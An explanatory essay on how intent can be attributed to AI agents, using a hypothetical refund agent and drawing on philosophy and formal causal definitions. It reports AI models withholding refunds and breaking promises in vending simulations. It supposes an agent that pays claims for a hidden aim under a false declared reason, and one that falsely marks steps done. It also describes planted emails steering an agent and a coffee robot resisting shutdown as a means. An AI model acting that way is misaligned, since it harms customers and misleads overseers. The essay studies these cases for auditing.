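# Attributing an AI agent's actions to its intent: how intentions are formed, inferred, recorded and constrained

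## What does "intent" mean when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a language model connected to tools, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. According to *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), businesses already use agents to issue refunds, change cloud infrastructure, manage credentials and approve spending. When such an action does harm or looks odd afterwards, people ask what the agent intended, much as they would ask about an employee. For an agent, that question conflates three things: what a person authorised, what the agent output about its own action, and what led it to choose that action. Each has to be established from different evidence, and some of that evidence is much better than the rest.

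*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that handles customers' refund requests at a financial services firm, 200 on a given day. The agent can read customer email, the customer database and the firm's refund policy, and it can call a payment system. The firm's compliance team wants proof that, for every refund, the agent had the authority to pay it, checked the policy, opened only the records it was entitled to see and left a trail that an outsider can verify.

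Suppose an auditor examines a $480 refund that the agent paid to a customer who complained that the firm had charged her card twice. The agent may pay up to $500 on its own. That limit comes from a simulation that McCann ran, while the customer and the $480 refund are illustrative. The auditor asks who authorised the payment, what the agent thought it was doing, and why it chose to pay.

### From request to payment

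*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how an agent works using the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a refund agent could run on the same pattern. Software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

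For the $480 refund, the model might request the customer's payment history on the first pass. The result, two identical charges a minute apart, goes into the prompt. On the next pass the model requests the refund policy, then a payment of $480 to her card, then an email telling her about it. In McCann's simulation, 200 refund requests led to 847 proposed actions, a little over four each. The refund is therefore a short chain of choices, and the auditor may need an explanation for any of them.

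To move the money, the model outputs a structured request, called an action proposal, which has no effect until other software carries it out. Before that happens, a component called an action gate can allow the proposal, refuse it or escalate it to a person. Many systems have no such gate. Fatmi criticizes current agent frameworks for combining proposal and execution in a single step.

Codex also shows that an agent can leave clearer evidence of its actions than of its reasoning. Its tool calls go back into the prompt in readable form, but the model's reasoning goes back as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a compacted version, which is also partly encrypted. An auditor with only the firm's copy of such a log could see which tools the agent called, but would have only a few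 lines explaining why.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the developer, which trains the model, from the deployer, which builds and runs the system around it, and the user, who gives the system a goal. The deployer is also commonly called the operator. In the refund case, the developer is an AI company, and the operator is the firm itself or a vendor it hired. The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, is the firm. The customer is an affected third party.

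"Principal" also has a wider use. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies the word to Anthropic, operators and users, meaning everyone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. A customer who types into a chat window is a user and therefore a principal, but if she sends an email that the agent opens with a tool, her words are information and any instructions in them do not bind the agent. The channel makes no difference to the auditor, because only the firm can authorise the $480, whichever way she asks for it.

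### Three things called intent

Each of the auditor's questions concerns a different kind of intent.

| Term | What it is | Auditor's question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A record of what the principal has authorised, with its limits and expiry | Who authorised this? | The firm's documents and settings |
| Emitted intent | What the agent outputs before acting: an action proposal with a declared reason | What did the agent take itself to be doing? | The agent's output, so far as it is sincere |
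| Operative intention | The aim that in fact explains the choice, whatever the agent says about it | Why did it choose this action? | Inference |

A mandate is narrower than what the principal wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a person who tells a system to pay a bill but wants the payment scheduled for a later date on a credit card. It counts a stated goal as misaligned if at least one sequence of actions would achieve everything stated and still miss the true goal. Most one-line instructions to an agent would be misaligned by this definition. The refund firm surely wants its agent to spot a customer who claims a double charge every month. If nobody wrote that down, the mandate doesn't cover it, and the auditor would report a badly drafted mandate rather than a breach.

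In McCann's system, emitted intent is a finite piece of data with an action, a target, parameters and a context. For the refund, these would be "pay", the customer's card, $480, and the complaint together with the policy that applies. A declared reason adds the agent's own statement of its goal and grounds, for instance that the payment history confirms a duplicate charge.

Operative intention is the difficult one, because philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and it is also unclear whether a language model has any. The auditor can start from a more modest premise, that something about the agent explains why it paid this claim and which other claims it would pay.

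Recent papers use the word "intent" for all of these, which causes confusion. McCann's "intent" is the proposal itself, so a gate can allow or deny an intent. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), uses "agent intent" for the purpose that the organisation, the agent's assigned role and its developer have set for it. The organisation's rules take precedence over the role's, and the role's over the developer's. The system checks the user's request, which the paper calls "user intent", against that purpose. An authorised tool call can therefore "violate intent", which would make little sense if "intent" meant the proposal, as it does for McCann.

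Two other papers differ in the same way. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats an intent as something the system receives from a requester and gives an identifier. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats it as what the agent's behaviour is directed towards, which is close to operative intention. A vendor that promises to "log the agent's intent" could mean any of these, so the buyer should ask which.

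### How they come apart

An honest agent can misread its mandate. Suppose the firm's $500 limit applies per customer per month, but the agent thinks it applies per payment. It refunds the $480, then refunds another $480 for a second double charge the same week, and declares both times that the sum is within the limit. The declared reason matches the agent's operative intention, but both rest on a misreading of the mandate.

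*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes two misreadings that are much cruder than that and can be explained without deceit. In one, a user asks an agent to "request $30", and the agent proposes a transfer that would send money out of the user's account. In the other, the agent wrongly takes an instruction as permission to pay overdue tickets.

An agent can also give a false reason for an authorised action. Suppose the agent pays the $480 refund and declares that it has confirmed a duplicate charge. The charge was a duplicate, and the sum is under the limit. But suppose also that the operator scores the agent on how many complaints it closes, and the agent has come to pay any claim below $500, duplicate or not. A gate that checks the amount and the payee will correctly pass the refund, because the firm authorised it. An auditor who checks only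 the authorisation will miss that the same aim will lead the agent to pay a fraudulent claim later. Fatmi's paper, which proposes a gate of this kind, explicitly leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope.

In simulated businesses, agents have done nearly the opposite and withheld refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a test by the company Andon in which AI models compete at running vending machines. Over six runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54, while the winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, refunded $655. In the reasoning text from one run, Opus 5 treated leaving refund emails unanswered as a way to save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) with no clear penalty. Without that text, which happened to reveal the aim, an observer could as easily have attributed the unanswered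 emails to a backlog or a fault.

Intent is harder to determine in an earlier case. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise the bank balance after a year, agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then went back on its promise. The broken promise alone doesn't show whether the promise was false when the model made it or the model settled on a different course later.

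Finally, an agent can give a true reason for something it had no authority to do. Suppose the firm overcharged the customer by $620. The agent proposes to pay the full sum and declares that this is over its limit, that approval would take until Monday, and that the customer needs the money now. All of this is true and is why the agent chose to pay, but the payment is still outside its mandate.

McCann's simulated gate refused 312 of the 847 proposals and sent another 112 to a person. The refusals were for violations such as exceeding the refund limit or trying to open customer records without authorization. These counts don't distinguish an agent that misunderstood the limit from one that understood it and exceeded it anyway.

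### Observable, attributable, governable

An intent is observable if someone can read it before the effect occurs. It is attributable if someone can trace it to a particular agent run, mandate and person. It is governable if someone can still refuse, change or withdraw it before the effect occurs. Shavit and colleagues recommend similar properties, which they call legibility, attributability and interruptibility, but their legibility includes a ledger that the user reviews afterwards. A ledger entry made after the $480 has left the account is useful to the auditor, but it does not make the intent observable in this stricter sense.

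Engineers can give emitted intent all three properties, because they control its form and when it appears. For example, the operator can require a proposal in a fixed format before any payment. The format affects how reliably software can read the decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that models stated with the actions they then took. When software extracted the decision from free text, the two seemed to disagree in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another, but the text mentioned several possible actions in passing and the software often picked the wrong one. When the models had to put the decision in an explicit tag, disagreement fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. A tagged decision is therefore a good guide to what the agent will do next, but it isn't evidence of why. Going by the paper's title, the remaining gap is in the reasoning that comes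 before the decision.

Attribution requires intact links between an action and what led to it. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) calls for a clear causal chain from the human who delegated the task, through the agent's planning, to the action. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier that links it to its user. The refund proposal would include the run's identifier, the version of the mandate in force and the name of the manager who issued it.

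An action gate then makes the proposal governable, but only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach through its tools and permissions. If that space includes a stray password for the bank's web page, the record of proposals covers only some of what the agent does. Some designs try to close off such routes by letting the agent's program produce only proposals.

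None of this engineering reveals the agent's operative intention. An operator can require the agent to declare a reason and check that it is present and well formed, but a false reason passes those checks as easily as a true one. Asking the agent afterwards is worse. Shavit and colleagues warn that the agent is then likely to make up its reasoning, and that models sometimes do not rely even on their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before they answer or act.

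Otherwise, researchers must infer intent from behaviour and from whatever the model's text and internal states reveal, and careful ones qualify their conclusions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which analyses an agent's decisions without modelling its beliefs, claims only that an agent "shows evidence of intending" an outcome, since an agent acting at random might do the same things by chance. The auditor can get a definite answer about the mandate if the firm kept the document, and about the proposal if the operator built the gate. She can expect at most a well-supported hypothesis about why the agent paid this customer.

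## How does an agent come to have an intention?

To explain why the refund agent paid, we need to say what an intention is. Philosophers who study human action have offered three main answers: the description under which a person acts, the desire and belief that cause the action, and the plan the person has settled on. In the late 1980s, AI researchers built the idea of a settled plan into software, and an auditor can open such a program and read a list of its intentions. A language-model agent has no such list, although it often writes text that looks like one.

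### The description that answers "why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question still applies if the agent answers "For no particular reason", but not if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that".

Her best-known example is a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action, and each one after the first answers the question "why?" about the one before it. The refund has a similar series of descriptions: the agent outputs a tool call, sends $480 to a card, pays back a duplicate charge and closes a complaint. People can accept all four descriptions and still disagree about which one explains the payment.

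An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man without intending to strike his father, though the man was his father. Similarly, if an AI agent pays a customer who turns out to be a fraudster, it has paid a fraudster but may not have intended to. Responsibility can extend beyond what was intended. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, notes that we also ask whether the person should have known that the description applied.

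Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he doesn't care, since he is only doing his job. Anscombe held that such an answer does not make the poisoning intentional. It would be a side effect, which he foresees but does not act to bring about. She then asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so, since anyone could then use his excuse.

One of her requirements limits the excuse: someone who accepts that P won't lead to Q can't be doing P in order that Q. An auditor could test the refund agent by showing it that the two charges were for separate orders. If the agent accepts this and still pays the refund, it isn't paying in order to correct a double charge.

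Anscombe did not treat intention as a separate event behind the action, so on her account the auditor need not look for such an event inside the machine. But her account relies on people being able to say what they are doing without observing themselves, and it is much less clear whether a language model's answers reflect the same ability.

### The reason that caused the action

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argued against Anscombe and others that reasons are causes. In the first of these essays, from 1963, he analysed a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, paired with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Alerting the prowler is the same action under another description, but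 his reason does not explain the action under that description.

In arguing that reasons cause actions, Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that being the reason why he did it. He thought the word "because" could mark this difference only if it was read causally. For example, the refund agent pays claims just to close complaints. When a charge really is a duplicate, that is a good reason for the payment, but it isn't what caused the agent to pay.

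This gives the auditor something to look for but no way to find it. Davidson also struggled to complete the theory. In 1963 he looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action, but by 1973 he had concluded that nobody could define the freedom to act without appealing to intention. He had also expected that intending to do something later would be easy to explain once he understood acting with an intention, but he came to think it the hardest notion of all and the one on which the others depend. Anyone who defines intention causally for AI systems has to deal with the same difficulties.

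### The plan that settles the question

A person can want to attend a meeting, believe that a tram would get her there, and still be undecided. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that once she decides, she has a plan that reduces the thinking she has to do. Thinking takes time and the world changes meanwhile, so an agent that reweighed all its options at every moment would get little done. Having planned to attend, she works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss the meeting, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

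Such plans are usually partial. Someone can decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. An agent's plans also have to be consistent with each other. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan that leaves the payment method open. Plans must also be fairly stable, though an agent with incomplete knowledge must sometimes give one up.

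Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, made that stability precise by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, gave a slightly different version, which defines a "persistent goal":

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p) )

Here x is the agent, p is what it wants to achieve, and q is its reason for keeping the goal. BEL means "believes" and GOAL means "has as a goal". The diamond means "at some point", the box means "from now on", and UNTIL(A, B) means that B stays true until A is true. So the agent believes p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. An agent intends an action when it has the persistent goal of having done the action while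 believing throughout that it was doing it.

For the refund, let p be "the customer has her $480 back" and q be "the firm owes it to her". The agent may drop the goal if it learns that her bank has already returned the money, that no payment can ever reach her, or that the second charge was for a second order, but not because forty new emails have arrived. Levesque and colleagues mention that the escape clause q can include an expiry date in commitments between several agents. A firm could likewise use q to end an agent's commitment when the agent's mandate runs out.

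### A program with its intentions on file

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. If the firm had built its refund agent this way, the $480 case might go as follows.

1. The agent updates its beliefs. It reads the complaint and the payment history, and stores the fact that the firm charged the customer twice.
2. It generates options. Its standing goal is to settle valid complaints, and it finds two ways to do so here: return the money to her card or give her store credit.
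3. It commits to one. The customer has also asked the firm to close her store account, and the agent already intends to do that. A filter therefore discards the store credit. The card refund survives and becomes an intention.
4. It selects a plan from a library of known methods: check the policy, pay, email the customer. It leaves the wording of the email for later.
5. It acts, and records whether each step worked.
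6. It reconsiders if something important changes. If the bank reports, before the payment goes out, that it has already reversed the second charge, the agent drops the refund.

On the fifth step, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes a failed attempt from no attempt, because a failed bank robbery changes the world in a way that staying at home does not. An auditor would likewise want to distinguish a payment that the bank rejected from one that the agent never sent.

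The sixth step is the hardest to design. Bratman and colleagues add an "override" to the filter, so that some events can reopen a settled plan, and they illustrate it with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a replacement tube for a broken display but finds that the contrast is just turned off, so reconsidering the plan saves a tube. In another scenario, the old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it, but working this out takes more time than the repair saves. In a third, Rosie is right to ignore a slightly better spare tube, because comparing the two would have kept it from more important work.

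No setting of the override works for every such case. A refund agent will be slow if it reopens its cases whenever an email arrives, but if it never reopens them, it will sometimes pay a customer whose bank has already refunded them.

Most importantly for the auditor, all of this is recorded. Teaching slides from the University of Liverpool show a BDI system with separate stores for beliefs, plans, events and "intention stacks", and commands for deleting goals from them. She could look up what the agent intended at the moment it paid. She could also trust the entry in a way that she can't trust a declared reason, because the program uses this store to select its next action. If someone deletes the intention, the refund stops, so the link between intention and action is very close to Davidson's "because".

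The store can also separate aims from side effects. In Rao and Georgeff's example, an agent believes that having a tooth filled always causes pain, but it can intend the filling without intending the pain. Cohen and Levesque get a similar result but define intention in terms of belief and goal. Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a separate attitude, which lets a designer choose how persistently the agent keeps an intention.

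An auditor reading the store has to check the code under each label, because the programmer chose the labels and a plan called "confirm duplicate" might confirm nothing. The Liverpool slides also include a command that declares a goal achieved, after which the system behaves as if it had been. An entry can therefore show that the agent treated the complaint as settled when the customer still hasn't got her money.

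### Where a language model's goals come from

A language-model agent has a prompt and weights, a large set of numbers that training has adjusted. Neither contains a place where the software looks up the current intention. When the model requests a $480 payment, several things may have influenced the request.

Training is the least visible source of an agent's intentions. Developers first train a model to predict text and then reward it for outputs that score well, which can leave it with tendencies that nobody wrote down as goals, such as finishing tasks quickly or placating people who complain. The operator then adds standing instructions, such as "Settle valid complaints promptly" or, in the vending-machine simulation, the instruction to maximise the bank balance. Finally, someone makes the request that starts the run, perhaps a clerk who asks the agent to clear the morning's queue.

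The customer's email is meant only as information, but the model reads it in the same prompt as its instructions, so a line such as "your manager has already approved this" may influence it much as an instruction would. Models are often trained to rank these sources, but the ranking is another learned tendency and may fail under pressure. Finally, the agent writes subgoals for itself. It may note that it should look for other open complaints from the same customer, though nobody asked it to, and that note becomes part of the prompt on the next pass.

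If the operator keeps good logs, the auditor can read everything on this list except the training, but she can't tell from them how much each item influenced the agent's next step. One store determines that step in the BDI program, but in the language-model agent the whole prompt and all the weights produce it together, and a sentence in the prompt may have no effect.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, notes that a language model may reason fluently without keeping lasting commitments, but acknowledges that current agents revise their plans and keep working until they judge a delegated task complete. Something must keep them on course, and the plan that many of them write down is an obvious candidate.

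### What a written plan does

Suppose the refund agent begins by writing a to-do list, and the harness keeps that list in the prompt. The plan then persists as text that the model reads afresh on every pass, but nothing obliges the model to take the next item. This kind of persistence is weaker than the commitment Bratman had in mind.

The list is also a poor filter. No separate component checks a new option against it before the model considers that option, so the list only makes conflicting options less likely, as any relevant text might. The override that reopens settled questions is just as poorly controlled. Bratman and colleagues wanted the designer to tune it carefully, but a stranger could trigger it with an email saying "the earlier plan is cancelled".

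A written plan is more useful for coordination. A manager who reads "hold the second refund until Monday" can arrange the approval, and another agent can leave that customer alone. Both then need to be told if the plan changes. Levesque and colleagues show why with two drivers, one of whom is leading the other home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he must give up the goal of leading, and nothing in his own intention stops him from speeding off and leaving the other behind. They therefore define joint commitment so that anyone who finds the goal achieved or impossible takes on a new goal of telling the other. An operator could require the same of its agents, so that none drops a shared task without telling the others.

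The agent may also ignore the list. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket differs from the shopping list, the man has made a mistake, but if it differs from the notes, the detective has. An agent's to-do list can start as a plan, like the shopping list, and become a record, like the notes. If the agent pays without checking the payment history and then ticks off "check payment history", the list has become a false record of what it did. To find out whether a plan guided the behaviour, someone has to alter the plan and see whether the behaviour changes.

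The harness can lose the plan altogether. Suppose the agent has written that it will wait for approval before paying the second refund, but that line is lost when the harness compacts the conversation. On the next pass the agent pays, though it has not come to believe that waiting was achieved, impossible or pointless. By the formula for persistent goals, a goal that lapses for any other reason was never a persistent goal, so the agent never intended to wait. Levesque and colleagues reason in the same way when they reject their own first attempt at defining joint commitment.

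Bratman's later work allows a milder verdict. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes him as treating the demands on plans as demands of rationality, so that a person who ignores them is reasoning badly about what to do. On that view, the agent could have intended to wait and then failed as a planner. This is closer to how people treat a forgetful colleague, though the model didn't forget as a colleague does. Any commitment depended on both the model and the harness, and the harness lost its part when it shortened the conversation. So the remedy is probably to change how the operator's software shortens conversations rather than to train the model more.

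### Intention as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute intentions to a system without first finding them in its internal workings. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his proposal by comparing three ways to predict what a system, such as a housekeeping robot, will do. An observer can reason from the robot's physical parts, from how its makers designed it to function, or from its beliefs and goals. The third way is the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the robot is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent, although how well this strategy predicts its behaviour is an objective fact.

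One objection is that this view attributes intentions to too many things. Chris Leong, commenting on jbkjr's post, gives the example of a metal ball that a magnet moves around. An observer might predict the ball's movements well by treating it as if it had aims, yet few people would say that it has any. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that shoots at blue things. An onlooker, and perhaps the robot too, might conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue. Then it enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. It shoots the hologram repeatedly, to no effect, and ignores the projector. An observer who credited the robot with that goal would not have predicted this, though one who knew only that it fires at blue in its camera image would have.

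In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asks why a description in terms of goals that has fitted an AI system's behaviour so far should also hold in circumstances nobody has yet observed, which are the ones that matter for safety. jbkjr replies that the standard can be stricter, so that the attribution must also predict behaviour in new situations. To build a model that does so, an observer needs assumptions about how the system works inside, because a model that reflects the real causes is most likely to carry over. Shah agrees. This answers the objection to Dennett's stance, but the observer now needs some of the knowledge of the system's workings that the stance had seemed to make unnecessary.

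The stricter standard suits the refund agent. Suppose the agent receives 200 requests in a day, each for less than $500 and each from a customer the firm overcharged, and pays them all. "It aims to repay overcharged customers" and "it aims to close complaints" fit that record equally well. They imply different responses to a false claim for $300, so the auditor can learn more from one such claim than from another thousand honest ones.

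Even so, some researchers would rather avoid words like "aims" for language models. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), warns that as these systems get better at imitating human language, people more easily credit them with human minds. He recommends that we keep reminding ourselves that a model fundamentally generates likely continuations of a text. He accepts saying that a system "knows" or "thinks" as shorthand, so long as nobody draws conclusions from it that the mechanism doesn't support.

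A behavioural definition can be consistent with that warning. Suppose "the agent intends to close complaints" means that it would pay false claims as readily as true ones, and would stop paying if payment no longer closed the complaint. The statement then describes what the system does under stated conditions. It can be true whether or not the system has any inner life, and a few reruns could show it to be false. Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model from the larger system built around it, and anyone attributing intent should do the same. The same model may pay false claims under one set of instructions and refuse them under another, so an auditor who reports an intention should say which version of the whole system she tested.

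## How can an AI system's intention be defined so that it can be tested?

Machine-learning researchers often avoid the word "intention". One group defined lying for language models without reference to intent because the term had no clear meaning for such models, although the ordinary definition of a lie includes an intention to deceive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which mentions this group, proposes a definition of intention that an observer can test by changing a situation and watching what the system does. The definition doesn't require the observer to credit the system with a human mind, which was Shanahan's worry.

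The paper defines the intention with which an agent acts, which is roughly its reason for choosing as it did. In the opening example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. The definition applies this reasoning to any choice that a causal diagram can represent.

### Choices, outcomes and guarantees

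Such a diagram is called a structural causal influence model. It contains the agent's decision, chance variables that describe what happens in the world, and utility variables, which are numbers the agent tries to make large. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and an equation fixes the value of each variable except the decision. Randomness comes from outside factors, such as whether a customer's bank is online. A "setting" specifies the value of every outside factor. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks a decision based on what the agent can observe.

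An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. For example, the model can represent a guarantee that the plants will grow by fixing "the plants grow" as true whatever Alice does. Watering then no longer affects growth, but growth still affects everything it affected before.

According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In slightly simplified symbols:

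EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values π would give it)

Here π is the policy the agent followed, π′ is an alternative, EU is expected utility, Y is a set of outcome variables, and W is a set of settings. The left side is the expected utility of π, and the right side is the expected utility of π′ when the outcomes in Y are guaranteed. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in Y, in the settings W, if the inequality holds and no smaller Y or W would satisfy it.

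The diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so the definition correctly implies that Oedipus did not intend to kill his father. In his model, the man he killed on the road was a stranger.

### A complaint closed without payment

In a hypothetical example, an agent can close a complaint without paying the customer, which takes 1 unit of effort, or leave it open, which takes none. Closing it shortens tonight's queue (Q) and means the customer is never paid (P). If the complaint stays open, the queue stays long and a clerk pays the customer next week.

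Suppose one agent, the queue-clearer, gets 10 units of utility from Q and none from P, and another, the refund-avoider, gets 10 from P and none from Q.

| Option | Queue-clearer | Refund-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Close without paying | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Leave open | 0 | 0 |
| Leave open, with Q guaranteed | 10 | 0 |
| Leave open, with P guaranteed | 0 | 10 |
| Pay and close (added later) | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | −0.5 |

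Both agents close the complaint, because closing it is worth 9 and leaving it open is worth 0. If Q were guaranteed, the queue-clearer would leave the complaint open, since that would be worth 10 rather than 9, so it intends to shorten the queue. If P were guaranteed, leaving the complaint open would still be worth 0 and the agent would still close it, so the unpaid customer is a side effect. The refund-avoider intends to leave the customer unpaid, with the shorter queue as a side effect, yet the two agents' logs would be identical.

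Suppose the firm adds a third action, paying the claim and closing the complaint, which takes 0.5 off either agent's score. The queue-clearer switches to it, since 9.5 is better than 9. The refund-avoider doesn't, since −0.5 is much worse than 9. The firm can now tell apart two agents that it couldn't distinguish from the earlier record. It also learns that making payment easier fixes the queue-clearer's behavior but not the refund-avoider's.

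However, the queue-clearer does not intend for the customer to get her money. Guaranteeing that outcome would not raise the value of either other option to 9.5, so her payment is now a side effect, as her loss was before.

### Why the set of outcomes must be minimal

Suppose an agent gets 5 units from Q and 5 from P, and closing the complaint is still worth 9. Leaving it open is worth only 5 if just one of the two outcomes is guaranteed, so the agent would count as intending neither under a definition applied to one outcome at a time. But leaving it open is worth 10 if both are guaranteed, so the definition has to cover sets of outcomes.

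But testing sets of outcomes can also count unintended outcomes as intended. For the queue-clearer, guaranteeing Q and P together also makes leaving the complaint open worth 10. If every set that passed the test counted, the agent would intend P merely because someone had listed it with Q. Requiring the smallest set excludes P, because Q is enough by itself. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax, and no single benefit would have been enough. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she did not intend.

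The set of settings must also be minimal, to exclude luck. A spy sends signals to steer enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine happens to turn towards the mines anyway. The spy wanted that result, but guaranteeing it in those settings would change nothing, so he did not intentionally cause it there.

Minimality means that a full test takes a lot of computation. Ten outcomes form 1,023 non-empty sets, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

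### The definitions it builds on

Much of this comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under its definition, an agent intends to affect a variable if it passes a similar test, which also uses minimal sets. If so, the agent intends to bring about whichever of the variable's possible values has the highest expected utility. For example, suppose a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, and he intended the patient to survive.

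Ward and colleagues object to the added step. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't influence this, but it gets its highest reward when it happens. If an agent intends only the best possible outcome, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend the watching it actually caused. Under Ward and colleagues' own definition, the algorithm intends the watching it caused and does not intend the user to "watch" while asleep. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model its decision was an actual cause of that outcome.

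Both definitions depend on which alternatives the investigator compares. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. An auditor who asks why an agent closed a complaint should therefore say whether the alternative is leaving it open or paying.

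Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, mainly English, because he expects cases about algorithms to reach the courts before legislators have written new rules. He lists twelve conditions for a good definition:

- The agent must be aware of the result, or able to be, and must have been free to choose otherwise.
- It must actually do something, and its action must cause the result.
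- It must foresee the result, by its own estimates rather than a reasonable person's, but the result needn't be likely.
- If it intends an end, it also intends the necessary means.
- Side effects that are almost certain can count as intended in a weaker sense, which lawyers call oblique intent.
- An intention about the future requires a commitment to act.
- The judgement concerns the moment of acting and doesn't depend on success.

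Ward and colleagues discuss seven of Ashton's conditions and claim to meet all but the one about side effects.

### Foreseen harm, necessary means and failed attempts

The three accounts differ most clearly on foreseen harm. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) considers a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance money, knowing that everyone aboard will die. Suppose he values the payout at 100 and a day's shopping at 1, and loses some amount k if the passengers die. Even if the deaths were guaranteed whatever he did, he would still prefer bombing, worth 100 − k, to shopping, worth 1 − k, so he did not intend the deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and that of Ward and colleagues both give this result. It explains why he planted the bomb, but it doesn't fully capture what he is responsible for.

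Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it estimates that the side effect is almost certain given either its action or the success of its plan. The second condition covers the case where the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths are then unlikely, but they are certain if the owner's plan succeeds. The queue-clearer likewise obliquely intends to leave the customer unpaid. This test is much easier to apply than a test for an aim because it doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities.

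Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful at separating aims from side effects. Under one of its clauses, an agent aims at a result if it had an alternative that was less likely to cause that result. Read literally, the clause makes the bomber directly intend the deaths, since he could have chosen not to bomb. Ashton asks whether the clause is too strong and defends it as what courts do when they cannot know what the accused was thinking. That may suit a court, but an auditor who wants to predict what the queue-clearer will do next needs to distinguish its aims from its side effects, and the clause removes that distinction.

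In simple cases, the accounts agree that an agent intends the means necessary to its goal. The plane has to explode before the insurer pays, so the owner intends the explosion. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that fetches coffee. If the robot succeeds, it has intentionally obtained the beans, run the espresso machine and resisted being switched off, because each step was necessary for the coffee. This holds even if the robot doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

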